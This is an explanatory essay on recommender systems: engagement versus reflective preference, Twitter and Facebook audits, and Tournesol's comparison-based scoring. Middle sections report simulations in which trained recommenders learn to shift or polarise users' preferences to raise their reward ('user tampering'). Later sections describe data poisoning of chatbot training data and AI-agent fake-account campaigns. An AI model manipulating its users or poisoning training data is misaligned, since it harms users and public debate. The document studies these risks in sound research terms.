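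### Two selves and one screen

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a simple theory in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The platform cares only about making users happy, not about advertising revenue, but it can observe only how long they stay.

Suppose the user watches videos one at a time. Each is worth $v$ on average to the reflective self, until that self has had enough. After each video, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$. To watch a video, the person also gives up whatever they would otherwise have done, which is worth $W$. The impulsive self doesn't plan. With probability $p$, a video appeals to it so strongly that the person starts the next one without considering whether to stop. The paper calls $p$ "moreishness".

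Once the reflective self has had enough, the person leaves at the first video that fails to grab the impulsive self. Until then they keep watching, gain nothing and lose $W$ each time. The average number of videos watched, $T$, and the average net benefit, $S$, are therefore

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term comes from videos the person wanted and the second from videos they did not want. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if $S$ would be negative.

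Let $W=1$, $v=2$ and $q=0.8$, so that the person wants five videos on average, and let the platform choose ever more moreish ones:

| Moreishness $p$ | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, viewing rises by 80% and the user's benefit falls by 80%. Every experiment the platform runs along the way looks like a success, until the user suddenly deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no benefit.

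Suppose the platform keeps $p$ at 0 and finds videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, raising $q$ to 0.875. The person wants eight videos, watches eight, and gets a benefit of 8. In the third row of the table, the person also watches eight but gets a benefit of only 2. A platform that looks only at average viewing time can't tell these two situations apart.

Moreishness can come with higher quality, as when a cliffhanger makes a series both better and harder to stop watching. If every increase of 0.1 in $p$ also added 0.08 to the value of a video, the benefit in this example would rise from 5 to a peak of 6, at $p=0.5$. But a platform maximising viewing would raise $p$ to about 0.9, where the person would watch nearly fourteen videos and get no benefit.

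Viewing time can also mislead for reasons other than impulse. Someone may watch a long set of instructional videos when one short video would have taught them the same thing. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising viewing is close to the best a platform can do for its users if none of its content is very moreish and all of it is of roughly equal value. They compare moreish content to crisps and less moreish content to salad, and suggest that a platform find out which it is serving by asking people how long they had meant to stay.

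The model shows mathematically that more viewing doesn't always make users better off, but it doesn't measure how much viewing and welfare diverge on any real service. It assumes that a user's reflective self correctly predicts how a visit will go on average. This favors platforms, because it means nobody ends up worse off than if the platform did not exist. That result is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people felt slightly better after leaving Facebook, perhaps because people also open the app on impulse.

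### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured this gap by asking 806 American Twitter users about posts in their own feeds in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, hiding them while collecting them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order, without advertisements, and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

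The researchers used the chronological set to separate the algorithm's choices from the user's own, since someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any feed. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and also had GPT-4 rate the tweets, with broadly the same results. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological ones | Difference |
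|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. The algorithm left readers a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The team had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, reasoning that a company tests its feed to keep people coming back.

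The last two rows bear most directly on revealed preference. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, so engagement was of some use as a guide. For political tweets, they preferred the ones the algorithm had not selected. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. The two-selves model would predict this combination of more use and less approval, though the audit can't show that impulse was the reason. Some participants may enjoy insults to the other party but not want to admit it in a survey.

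Milli and colleagues then constructed a hypothetical feed from the survey answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and took each person's top ten from the roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's own selection, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan and hostile material.

As a side effect, the survey-based selection showed readers fewer tweets from their political opponents, which accounted for almost all of the fall in partisanship. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. When asked to choose deliberately, people seem to have preferred seeing fewer insults to their own side and hearing less from those they disagree with. The survey-based selection did not significantly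 improve readers' views of the other party compared with Twitter's. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced attacks on the other side and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side.

Nobody used these alternative feeds. The researchers built and judged them using the same answers from readers, and a reader who has just said that a tweet made them angry is likely to say they don't want more like it. The pool of tweets was also very small, and engagement ranking had picked half of it. Polite tweets from the other party might have scored well if there had been more of them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the researchers audited each feed only once.

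A newer study of X supports the main finding with a different measure. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and personal achievement. A language model rated which values the posts in their feeds expressed. The comparison covered only posts from accounts people followed, so strangers' posts could not explain the result. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values correlated at 0.30 with the values in those posts, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was slightly positive for Republicans.

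Likes and reposts fitted people's stated values fairly well. Replies fitted them much less well, and for Democrats ran slightly against them, presumably because people reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues suspect that users reply to posts that offend them, a system that weights replies heavily then shows them more such posts, and they reply again. This agrees with what X's former head of product said about ragebait. However, the personal data are thin, with only 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

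### Automatic behaviour and one's own group

If impulse explains the gap between what people click and what they judge worth seeing, the gap should be wider when people act without thinking. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on people's tendency to favour members of their own group, a bias many would disown.

In a laboratory experiment, 981 Americans chose four films from a list. Each recommendation carried a stranger's name, which the researchers assigned at random to suggest different races and genders. Some participants had five minutes and a clock showing milliseconds, while the others had fifteen minutes and a calmer-looking clock. Participants with fifteen minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, but this effect was only marginally significant. The difference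 was 3.1 points among those with five minutes.

The team then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the rest, and the second placed them about 1 position higher.

In a second experiment, with 753 white men, participants' choices showed no significant bias in either condition, and the estimated bias was smaller for those in a hurry. Yet the algorithms trained on these choices still favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 positions with hurried data and 1.9 with unhurried data. Most of what makes one person pick one film is noise. An algorithm can average out that noise over many choices, so a small but consistent preference for familiar names becomes a larger part of what remains. Sorting then turns a tiny difference in predicted clicks into whole positions on the list. But the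 algorithm would also amplify a preference that appeared in this sample by chance, so the first experiment is better evidence that haste matters.

Outside the laboratory, the researchers compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learns mostly from scrolling and tapping. People You May Know, which suggests new friends, learns from a decision users say they make more carefully. On video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each personal post among the first 60 posts in their feed. Among posts users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. For friend suggestions, tested with 436 of these users, the researchers found no such difference and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places. In India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims, the News Feed gap was 1.11 places. The Indian sample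 was too small to learn much about friend suggestions.

The difference was only a little over one place in 60, but it was enough to rank the own-group posts that people wanted least above out-group posts from the next quarter of their preferences. This suggests that what users said they wanted had little influence on the order. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, the Facebook comparison is only suggestive evidence about the effect of haste.

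Their participants' stated preferences showed almost no racial or religious bias, whereas Twitter users' stated preferences excluded the other party. People evidently keep some bias towards their own side even after reflection, at least in politics. Asking people what they want can correct for hasty choices, but their answers will still reflect any prejudice they are content to hold.

### Changing users instead of serving them

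A platform can change its users' tastes as well as misread them. A system rewarded for future clicks can raise its score by turning users into people who click more, or whose clicks are easier to predict. This can happen without anyone intending it if the training method keeps whatever behavior raises the score.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training leads an algorithm to take this route. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. In one test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for both is zero. The researchers added a loophole that makes one number easier to guess in the next round if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the other.

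Programs given ordinary training did not learn to exploit the loophole of giving a bad answer now for an easier question later, since each update only corrects the latest guess. Population-based training runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When this was added, programs in large populations often learned to exploit the loophole, although their goal had not changed.

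The team also built a simple simulated news site. Showing a reader an article raised that reader's interest in similar articles, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed its readers' interests more and replaced its audience faster. The audience usually ended up as a single type of reader. Moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made earlier, largely closed the loophole in the guessing test but did not work on the news site.

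On real platforms, the software that ranks a feed, such as X's ranker, is usually of the first, short-sighted kind. But companies also run rival versions of a feed for weeks and keep whichever has the best figures. This resembles replacing the worst fifth with the best, except that managers do it, though Krueger and colleagues did not test this practice.

Reinforcement learning makes the concern more direct, because it trains a system by trial and error to maximise total reward over time. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender of political media and trained it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The recommender learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably. Evans and Kasirzadeh call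 this "user tampering". They argue that remedies for similar problems, in which a system interferes with its own reward signal, don't carry over, because influencing users is part of what any recommender does.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell train a model on records of past behaviour to forecast, before a new recommender is released, how it would change users' preferences. They then penalise changes that depart too far from a baseline the designers consider safe. In their simulations, this reduced manipulation and still produced engagement. Choosing the baseline is hard because it has to allow for welcome changes in taste, such as those caused by a good documentary about birds.

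These results all come from simulations in which researchers programmed the users to be changeable. The results show that common training methods can find and use this strategy, but not that any deployed system does so. The possibility is worth taking seriously because Google engineers reported in 2019 that they had tested SlateQ, a reinforcement learning recommender that aims at long-term engagement, on live YouTube traffic. Switching on X's algorithmic feed also changed some users' opinions and whom they followed. We still lack evidence that a system selected posts *because* they would change people in a profitable direction. A platform could test for this by comparing a recommender trained on long-term rewards with one trained on short-term rewards, and checking whether users of the first drift further towards whatever keeps them watching.

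The law professor Cass Sunstein, interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'*, prefers to define manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This definition does not require intent, so a feed that exploits impulse is manipulative whether or not it changes anyone's tastes. Sunstein still likes recommendation algorithms, and is grateful when one finds a new book on constitutional law.

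### Is this an AI alignment problem?

AI alignment is the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Recommenders are a case of it in a modest sense, because their designers hope for satisfied users but train the systems to get clicks. The difference matters to billions of people. Krueger and colleagues use recommendation as an example for this reason.

Hoang, the lead researcher behind Tournesol, has defended the much bolder claim that YouTube's recommender could reach human-level general intelligence within about ten years. It learns from an immense library of videos about the world and from the reactions of some two billion people, and better recommendations bring in more money. Such a system might learn to make its predictions come true, for instance by recommending videos that predict a fall in a share price until people sell.

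Even people sympathetic to Tournesol had doubts about this. Each recommendation earns very little, so a vastly larger model could cost more to run than it brought in. A company trying to build general intelligence would probably get there before YouTube, which wasn't trying. A recommender also can't rewrite its own design or make videos, though with so many already uploaded, choosing one may come close to making one. The evidence so far supports the doubters. The most general AI systems have come from companies that set out to build them, and companies such as X have borrowed from those systems for their recommenders.

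A different argument does not assume that YouTube becomes superintelligent. It holds that if recommenders degrade what voters and officials know, societies will handle every serious danger worse, including advanced AI. Its supporters worry less about false news than about important news that hardly anyone sees. They point out that a major United Nations climate report got little attention because it appeared at the same time as Lionel Messi's move to Paris Saint-Germain. Newspapers would have favoured Messi too, so the example is weak evidence about algorithms. The broader claim that democracies began to decline as social media spread rests on timing, and experiments on feeds give it only limited support. Work on recommenders also competes with more direct work on AI safety, and people who expect very powerful AI within a few years doubt that better feeds could improve public debate in time.

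The more practical argument for Tournesol is that its data could help researchers who want machines to learn human values. They need examples of people's considered judgments, and a public collection of comparisons would let them test their methods on real disagreements, mistakes and attempts at sabotage. Companies that train chatbots have since gathered very large sets of human comparisons, but they keep much of this data private. An early critic of the project raised a more basic problem, also seen in online shops, where a buyer may give one star to a parcel that has not arrived yet. Deliberate ratings can also be careless, mistaken or dishonest, and software that learns from them has to allow for that.

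## How does Tournesol turn comparisons of videos into scores?

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") is a website and browser extension that turns volunteers' comparisons of videos into scores and recommends the videos that score highest. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a scientist at the Swiss university EPFL who also makes science videos for YouTube, founded it with a few friends. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang traced the project to five years of discussions at EPFL about the safety of large algorithms, and to a YouTuber's alarm at troll campaigns. The group spent about a year building the site in their spare time, and in April 2021 they created the non-profit Tournesol Association to support it. They hope large companies will eventually use the scores in their own recommendations, though Hoang admitted this would be hard to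 achieve.

### What a contributor does

A contributor picks two videos they have watched, and the site shows them side by side. The contributor then moves a slider towards the better one, or leaves it in the middle if the two are equal. The slider had a scale from 0 to 100 in 2021 and now has 21 positions, which we can number from −10 (the left video is far better) to 10 (the right one is far better). VentureBeat notes that contributors can't see how others have judged a pair. This matters because research on upvotes has found that one extra vote can attract many more.

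By default, Tournesol users choose only which video "should be largely recommended". They are judging what other people should see, whereas Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users what they themselves wanted to see more of. Someone may want to watch a comedian and still think that a video about vaccines should be recommended more widely.

Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria:

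| Criterion | A video scores high if it... |
|---|---|
| Reliable and not misleading | gives nearly all viewers a more accurate picture of the world, despite their biases |
| Important and actionable | deals with major consequences and offers plans that would make a large difference |
| Engaging and thought-provoking | makes a wide audience curious or leads them to question their beliefs |
| Encourages better habits | motivates viewers to improve themselves |
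| Clear and pedagogical | helps viewers understand everything that leads to the conclusion |
| Layman-friendly | is accessible to a very large audience |
| Diversity and inclusion | celebrates diversity and appeals to minority groups |
| Resilience to backfiring risks | is safe to show to all sorts of viewers, with little risk of misunderstanding |
| Entertaining and relaxing | entertains and relaxes |

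Hoang and colleagues expected most contributors to rely on the criteria's names without reading the definitions. In their early data, most criteria were weakly correlated, but reliability, clarity and resilience to backfiring overlapped somewhat. The software scores each criterion separately, and visitors can choose how much each counts in their recommendations.

The 2021 version also let contributors rate their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 3, and it recorded how long they took and how they moved the slider. The team hoped to use these records to tell considered judgments from hasty ones, which would address the problem Agan and colleagues found with hurried choices, but this was still a research plan.

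Contributors can mark each video they compare as public or private. If either video in a pair is private, Tournesol keeps the comparison only on its server. Otherwise, it publishes the comparison in a database that anyone can download. Private judgments still affect the shared scores, so people can judge a politically sensitive video without making their opinion public. In the current code, keeping a judgment private halves its weight.

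### Six steps from comparison to score

Tournesol calls its scoring software Solidago and publishes it as free software, so that anyone can install Tournesol's *Solidago* and run it on other data. Tournesol's *Pipeline*, a page of the software's documentation, lists six steps:

1. Trust propagation estimates which accounts belong to real, separate people.
2. Preference learning turns each contributor's judgments into that person's own scores.
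3. The assignment of voting rights sets how much each contributor counts for each video.
4. Scaling puts the contributors' scores on a common scale.
5. Aggregation combines them into one score per video.
6. Post-processing converts the results into numbers between −100 and 100 for display.

The rest of this section is about preference learning, which uses only one person's judgments at a time. Tournesol's developers describe the resulting model as an "algorithmic representative" that can take part in collective decisions when the person is busy or asleep.

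### The Bradley-Terry model

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out in 1929 how to rate chess players who had not all played one another. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same idea in 1952, and it now carries their names. The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a score $\theta$ and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one item beats the other:

$$P(v \text{ beats } w)=\frac{e^{\theta_v}}{e^{\theta_v}+e^{\theta_w}}$$

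Two videos with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison. A video that leads by one point is 2.7 times as likely to win as to lose, and one that leads by 1.1 points is three times as likely. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed results most probable by minimising a "loss", the negative logarithm of that probability.

The model can score videos without a comparison of every pair. If a contributor has compared A with B and B with C, it can estimate the gap between A and C. It also works when comparisons contradict each other, as happens when people are asked to make many in a row. If a contributor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all equally strongly, the three videos get the same score.

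Bradley and Terry assumed that one side wins, but Tournesol's slider also records by how much. In 2021 the site dealt with this by putting the slider's position straight into the old formula. Let $t$ be the left video's score minus the right video's, and let $r$ be the contributor's judgment from −10 to 10. The loss for one comparison was

$$\ln\left(1+e^{rt/10}\right)$$

If a contributor judged the videos equal, $r$ was 0 and the loss was $\ln 2$, whatever the scores were. Hoang and colleagues themselves noted that a judgment of "equal" therefore had the same effect as not contributing at all. This was a serious waste, because learning that two videos are equally good is quite informative.

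### The generalised model

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, some of whom belong to the Tournesol Association, described the replacement in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023). Their method starts from a "root law", which describes how likely each slider position is when two videos are of equal quality. Tournesol uses the simplest root law, in which every position is equally likely.

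If the videos are not equal, the model tilts those odds towards the better one by multiplying the probability of each position $r$ by $e^{-rt/10}$. The minus sign is there because a positive $r$ favours the right video, while a positive $t$ means that the left one has the higher score. The probabilities must still add up to one, so the model divides them by their total, which for a continuous slider is proportional to $\sinh(t)/t$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one comparison:

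$$\ln\frac{\sinh t}{t}+\frac{rt}{10}$$

A judgment of "equal" now pulls the two scores together, because when $r=0$ only the first part remains, and that part is smallest when $t=0$.

The software adds up this loss over all of a contributor's comparisons, then adds a penalty of $\frac{0.02}{2}\theta^2$ for each video. This penalty, called a prior, represents the assumption that scores are probably not enormous. The 0.02 comes from the standard deviation of 7 set in Tournesol's code, since $1/7^2$ is about 0.02. The total loss has exactly one minimum, which a computer can find quickly.

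Suppose a contributor has compared only two videos, once. By symmetry, their scores are equally far above and below zero. At the minimum, the gap $g$ in favour of the preferred video satisfies

$$\coth g-\frac{1}{g}+\frac{g}{100}=\frac{s}{10}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the preference, from 0 to 10, and $g/100$ comes from the prior. The table gives the solutions, along with the gaps that the 2021 formula would produce with the same prior.

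| Strength of preference | Gap, current model | Gap, 2021 formula with the same prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (from the prior alone) |
| 1 | 0.29 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.4 |

Under the old formula, a contributor who thought one video very slightly better would push the two videos' scores further apart than one who thought it far better. The formula treated a strength of 1 as a weak win and kept widening the gap between the scores, because a wider gap made that win more certain. Tournesol's 2021 version used different penalties, so this may not have happened on the site, but the problem shows why the team needed a new formula rather than just a special rule for ties.

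In the current model, the prior has little influence on moderate judgments. Without it, a strength of 5 would give a gap of 1.80 instead of 1.71. At a strength of 10 the prior is essential, because without it the best-fitting gap would be infinite. The steps of the slider also have very unequal effects. Moving from 9 to 10 adds 3.8 points to the gap, more than twice as much as moving from 0 to 5. A contributor who usually uses the ends of the slider therefore produces far more spread-out scores than a cautious one with the same opinions. Hoang and colleagues found such a pair in 2021. The two had judged similar videos, but one stayed near the middle of the slider and the other used more extreme positions.

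The chosen root law implies that a person comparing two equally good videos is as likely to call one far better as to call them equal, which is hard to believe. Fageot and colleagues also list a root law that favours the middle of the slider. With that law and the same prior, a preference of strength 1 would mean a gap of about 0.48 instead of 0.29. After a single comparison, the model would still rank the two videos the same way, but with many comparisons of different strengths the order could change. Fageot and colleagues leave open how the scores depend on the root law in general.

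The slider has 21 positions as a compromise. In simulations with 500 items, adding positions made the estimates more accurate, approaching the accuracy of a continuous slider, but people find it harder to choose among many positions.

### What happens when a judgment changes

Fageot and colleagues prove that their model is monotonic, meaning that judging a video more favourably never lowers its score, for any root law that meets some mild conditions. If a contributor changes an existing comparison in favour of a video and changes nothing else, that video's score goes up.

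The words "changes nothing else" matter because adding a favourable comparison can lower a video's score. Suppose a contributor prefers A to C by 5 and C to B by 5. The model scores A at about 1.63, C at 0 and B at −1.63. It predicts from the gap between A and B that the contributor would prefer A to B by about 7. If the contributor then compares A and B directly and prefers A by only 3, A's score falls to 0.89.

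This is reasonable for an estimate, since a chess player's narrow win over a supposedly weak opponent also suggests that the player is weaker than expected. But it may surprise a volunteer who wants to help a favourite video, and it gives a calculating volunteer a reason to exaggerate how much they prefer it.

Fageot and colleagues also prove a limit on how far one comparison can move a contributor's scores, which matters on a website where people often misclick. The limit exists only because the slider restricts the size of each judgment. But it is too loose to show how much an ordinary misclick matters. With Tournesol's prior, the limit is about 277 points, measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new lists of scores, while flipping the slider from one end to the other in the two-video example moves the scores by about 14. Tournesol relies on later steps to limit how much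 any one person can change the shared scores.

### What the scores leave out

One person's scores always average zero, so an average lecture gets a zero from someone who compares only superb lectures, and so does an average bad video from someone who compares only bad ones. This can also happen within one account. If a contributor compares mathematics videos only with each other and cooking videos only with each other, each group averages zero, even if the contributor thinks all the mathematics videos are better. A few comparisons between the groups would fix this. In the 2021 database, which pools everyone's comparisons, Hoang and colleagues found a dense core of videos and many others with only weak links to the rest. The scaling step deals with putting different people's scores on one scale.

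Some scores also have more evidence behind them than others, so the code stores an uncertainty with each score. Tournesol's *Preference learning* documentation shows that this is controlled by a "high likelihood range" setting with a threshold of 1. The software measures how far a video's score can move down, and how far up, before the logarithm of the likelihood drops by 1, which makes the contributor's judgments about 2.7 times less probable. Those two distances are the uncertainty.

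The two distances can differ greatly. After a single preference of strength 10, the gap of 10 could shrink by about 6.3 before the judgment became that improbable, but it could grow indefinitely without making the judgment any less probable, so the data place no upper limit on it. More comparisons narrow the range, particularly comparisons with videos that have similar scores. Fageot and colleagues left uncertainty as an open question in their 2023 paper, so the range is best read as a practical measure of how much the data constrain a score, not as an interval with a known chance of containing the true score.

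### Why not just ask for a rating?

Tournesol asks contributors to compare videos, although its scoring would be simpler if they gave each video a mark out of ten. Most websites use some form of rating, because it takes one click and people can give one after watching a single video. Hoang and colleagues rejected ratings because they feared that contributors would overuse the extreme marks, and that the same mark would mean different things to different people. For example, if demanding viewers rate the mathematics videos and easygoing ones rate everything else, the mathematics videos will look unreliable.

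Overuse of the top mark is especially harmful to a recommender, because the top-rated videos are the ones it has to choose between. Somebody who gives fifty videos ten out of ten hasn't indicated which is best. With comparisons, they can always separate two excellent videos.

Comparisons only partly solve the problem of personal scales. Contributors no longer have to decide what counts as a seven, but the cautious and emphatic contributors described above still mean different things by "far better". Letting contributors say only which video is better would remove this difference, but it would also remove the information about how much better the video is.

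In *Your 2 is my 1, your 3 is my 9* (2019), Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah defended ratings by proving that they can retain some information even when the scales are arbitrary. Suppose two reviewers each rate a different item, on private scales that nobody else knows. Their rankings are useless, because each reviewer has seen only one item. But if the items were assigned at random, one can use the ratings to guess which item is better and be right more than half the time. The method is to choose the higher-rated item with a probability above one half that increases with the difference between the ratings. The advantage over chance may be very small, though, and a contributor who had compared the two items directly would provide much more information.

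In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) review the published studies and find that most favour comparisons. The only exception they know of is Wang and Shah. They also suggest that the extra effort of comparing may improve the answers. Anyone can rate a climate denier's video as harmful, but deciding which of two good explanations of climate change deserves more viewers takes some thought. Their suggestion is plausible, given what Agan and colleagues found about haste, but a harder question can also tire people or drive them away. Hoang told VentureBeat that the lack of data is "by far" Tournesol's main limitation, and collecting judgments more slowly presumably contributes to it.

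### Asking both kinds of question

Fageot and colleagues proposed SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), a model that uses both ratings and comparisons. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose score separates good ratings from bad ones and is learned from the data. The same formula then covers ratings and comparisons, and the proofs of monotonicity and limited influence still apply in a slightly different form.

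The team tested SCoRa on synthetic data. They gave 100 imaginary items true scores, generated noisy answers from those scores, and checked how well the model recovered them. The simulated contributor had a fixed amount of effort to divide between comparisons and ratings. When both took the same effort and the team measured success by ordinary correlation with the true scores, mixing them brought no benefit, and comparisons alone did very slightly better than the alternatives.

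They then changed the set-up to resemble a recommender more closely. Each comparison was now assumed to take three or eight times as much effort as a rating. The contributor gave the ratings first, and the simulation used them to choose pairs for comparison, favouring items that seemed near the top. They also replaced ordinary correlation with a weighted version in which errors about the best items counted far more.

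In this setting, a mixture of ratings and comparisons did best. The largest reported gain came when a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating, all answers were yes-or-no, and the items fell into five known groups. The weighted correlation was about 0.6 with ratings or comparisons alone, and above 0.9 with both. The exact split hardly mattered, as long as each kind of question got at least 10% of the budget. The mixture works because ratings, which use less of the budget, quickly find the good items, and comparisons then put them in order.

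The budget in that case was a generous 100,000 units, enough for one simulated person to rate every item a thousand times. Fageot and colleagues concede that nobody will independently rate the same video many times. The weighting was also extreme, since an item five points better than another counted 148 times as much. The true scores came from a distribution in which a few items score far above the rest, so the result depends on a handful of items and sometimes on just one.

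The comparison-only strategy was also at a disadvantage because it had no ratings to guide it, so the simulation chose its pairs at random. Some of the benefit of mixing ratings and comparisons therefore comes from knowing which items to compare, and a first round of comparisons could in principle provide that information too.

We assumed how much more effort it takes to compare two items than to rate one, and for videos the assumed ratio may be too high, because most of the effort goes into watching. Once someone has watched a new video, rating it takes seconds, and comparing it with one they already know may not take much longer. But they may have watched the other video six months ago and remember little of it.

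A simulation also can't show how real contributors behave. The simulated contributors had a fixed opinion of every item and made random errors of a known kind. Changing the kind of error slightly made little difference, but real people get bored, change their minds, copy their friends and exaggerate to help a favourite. They may also use different criteria for ratings and comparisons, for example by rating how much they enjoyed a video but comparing how important two videos are. Combining the two kinds of answer would then measure neither enjoyment nor importance clearly.

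An experiment could settle much of this. Volunteers would spend the same amount of time rating videos, comparing them or doing both, and researchers would test which scores best predict the volunteers' later, more careful judgments. Tournesol is well placed to run such an experiment. By June 2026, the documentation for its preference-learning code allowed for direct "assessments" as well as comparisons, although the default model was still the one for comparisons, with the same prior.

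## How can fake accounts be kept from deciding the ranking?

When a site recommends what its contributors rate highly, anyone with a thousand fake accounts can choose what it recommends. Tournesol's founders think nearly all large algorithms have this problem, including their own. Hoang and colleagues write that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". A learning system gets its behaviour from its data, so someone who adds enough false data can change what the system does.

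Computer scientists call this data poisoning. A likely example is the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that publishes the same articles on hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the articles are probably meant mainly for the software that collects text for training chatbots.

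The obvious way to manipulate a site that counts opinions is a Sybil attack, in which one actor runs many fake accounts to gain the influence of many people. The computer scientist John Douceur described it in 2002 and argued that such attacks are practically always possible unless a central authority certifies identities.

The founders' principle is too strict as a general rule. Spam filters learn partly from messages that spammers wrote, and they still work well. The principle makes more sense as a warning about systems that somebody has a strong reason to attack, including any system that decides which political videos millions of people see.

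### What a fake crowd costs

In autumn 2025 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, tested seven platforms by buying fake engagement on them. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports that the centre paid about €252 for more than 100,000 units of engagement from over 30,000 fake accounts, or about a quarter of a cent each. Four weeks later, most of the platforms still hadn't removed most of the fake engagement.

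Running one's own accounts costs more. Most platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and dealers with racks of SIM cards sell these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A code cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. At the American price, 10,000 codes would cost $2,600. But when the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large dealer and over 90% of the time with another.

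Platforms remove large numbers of fake accounts. Meta acted against 1.1 billion on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and still estimated that about 5% of Facebook's daily users were fake.

Much of this activity is crude. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, bots on X inflated the view counts of fabricated videos about Democratic candidates. One clip had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts, according to UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*. Researchers could spot the fraud from these numbers alone, because a real audience of that size would have left more likes and reposts.

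AI can make fake accounts more convincing. A New York Times report from September 2026, carried by The Indian Express as *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, describes campaigns in which hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts and posted on them with little human help. In an Iranian campaign, nearly 80,000 people followed accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. Schroeder and colleagues explain that platforms generally detect fake accounts by looking for ones that behave too much alike to be independent, but AI agents can give each account its own style, timing and memory.

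There is much less evidence that such campaigns persuade anyone. News' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) describes them as relatively crude. One of the Israeli companies it also covers said it had been running a safety experiment. That company had bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 were active and they had limited success in engaging users, according to Okaz's *هل تحوّل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سلاح في حرب النفوذ؟* ("Has AI turned into a weapon in the war for influence?"). Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI disrupted an Iranian operation that wrote batches of political comments, and that OpenAI found little sign that the comments attracted much engagement.

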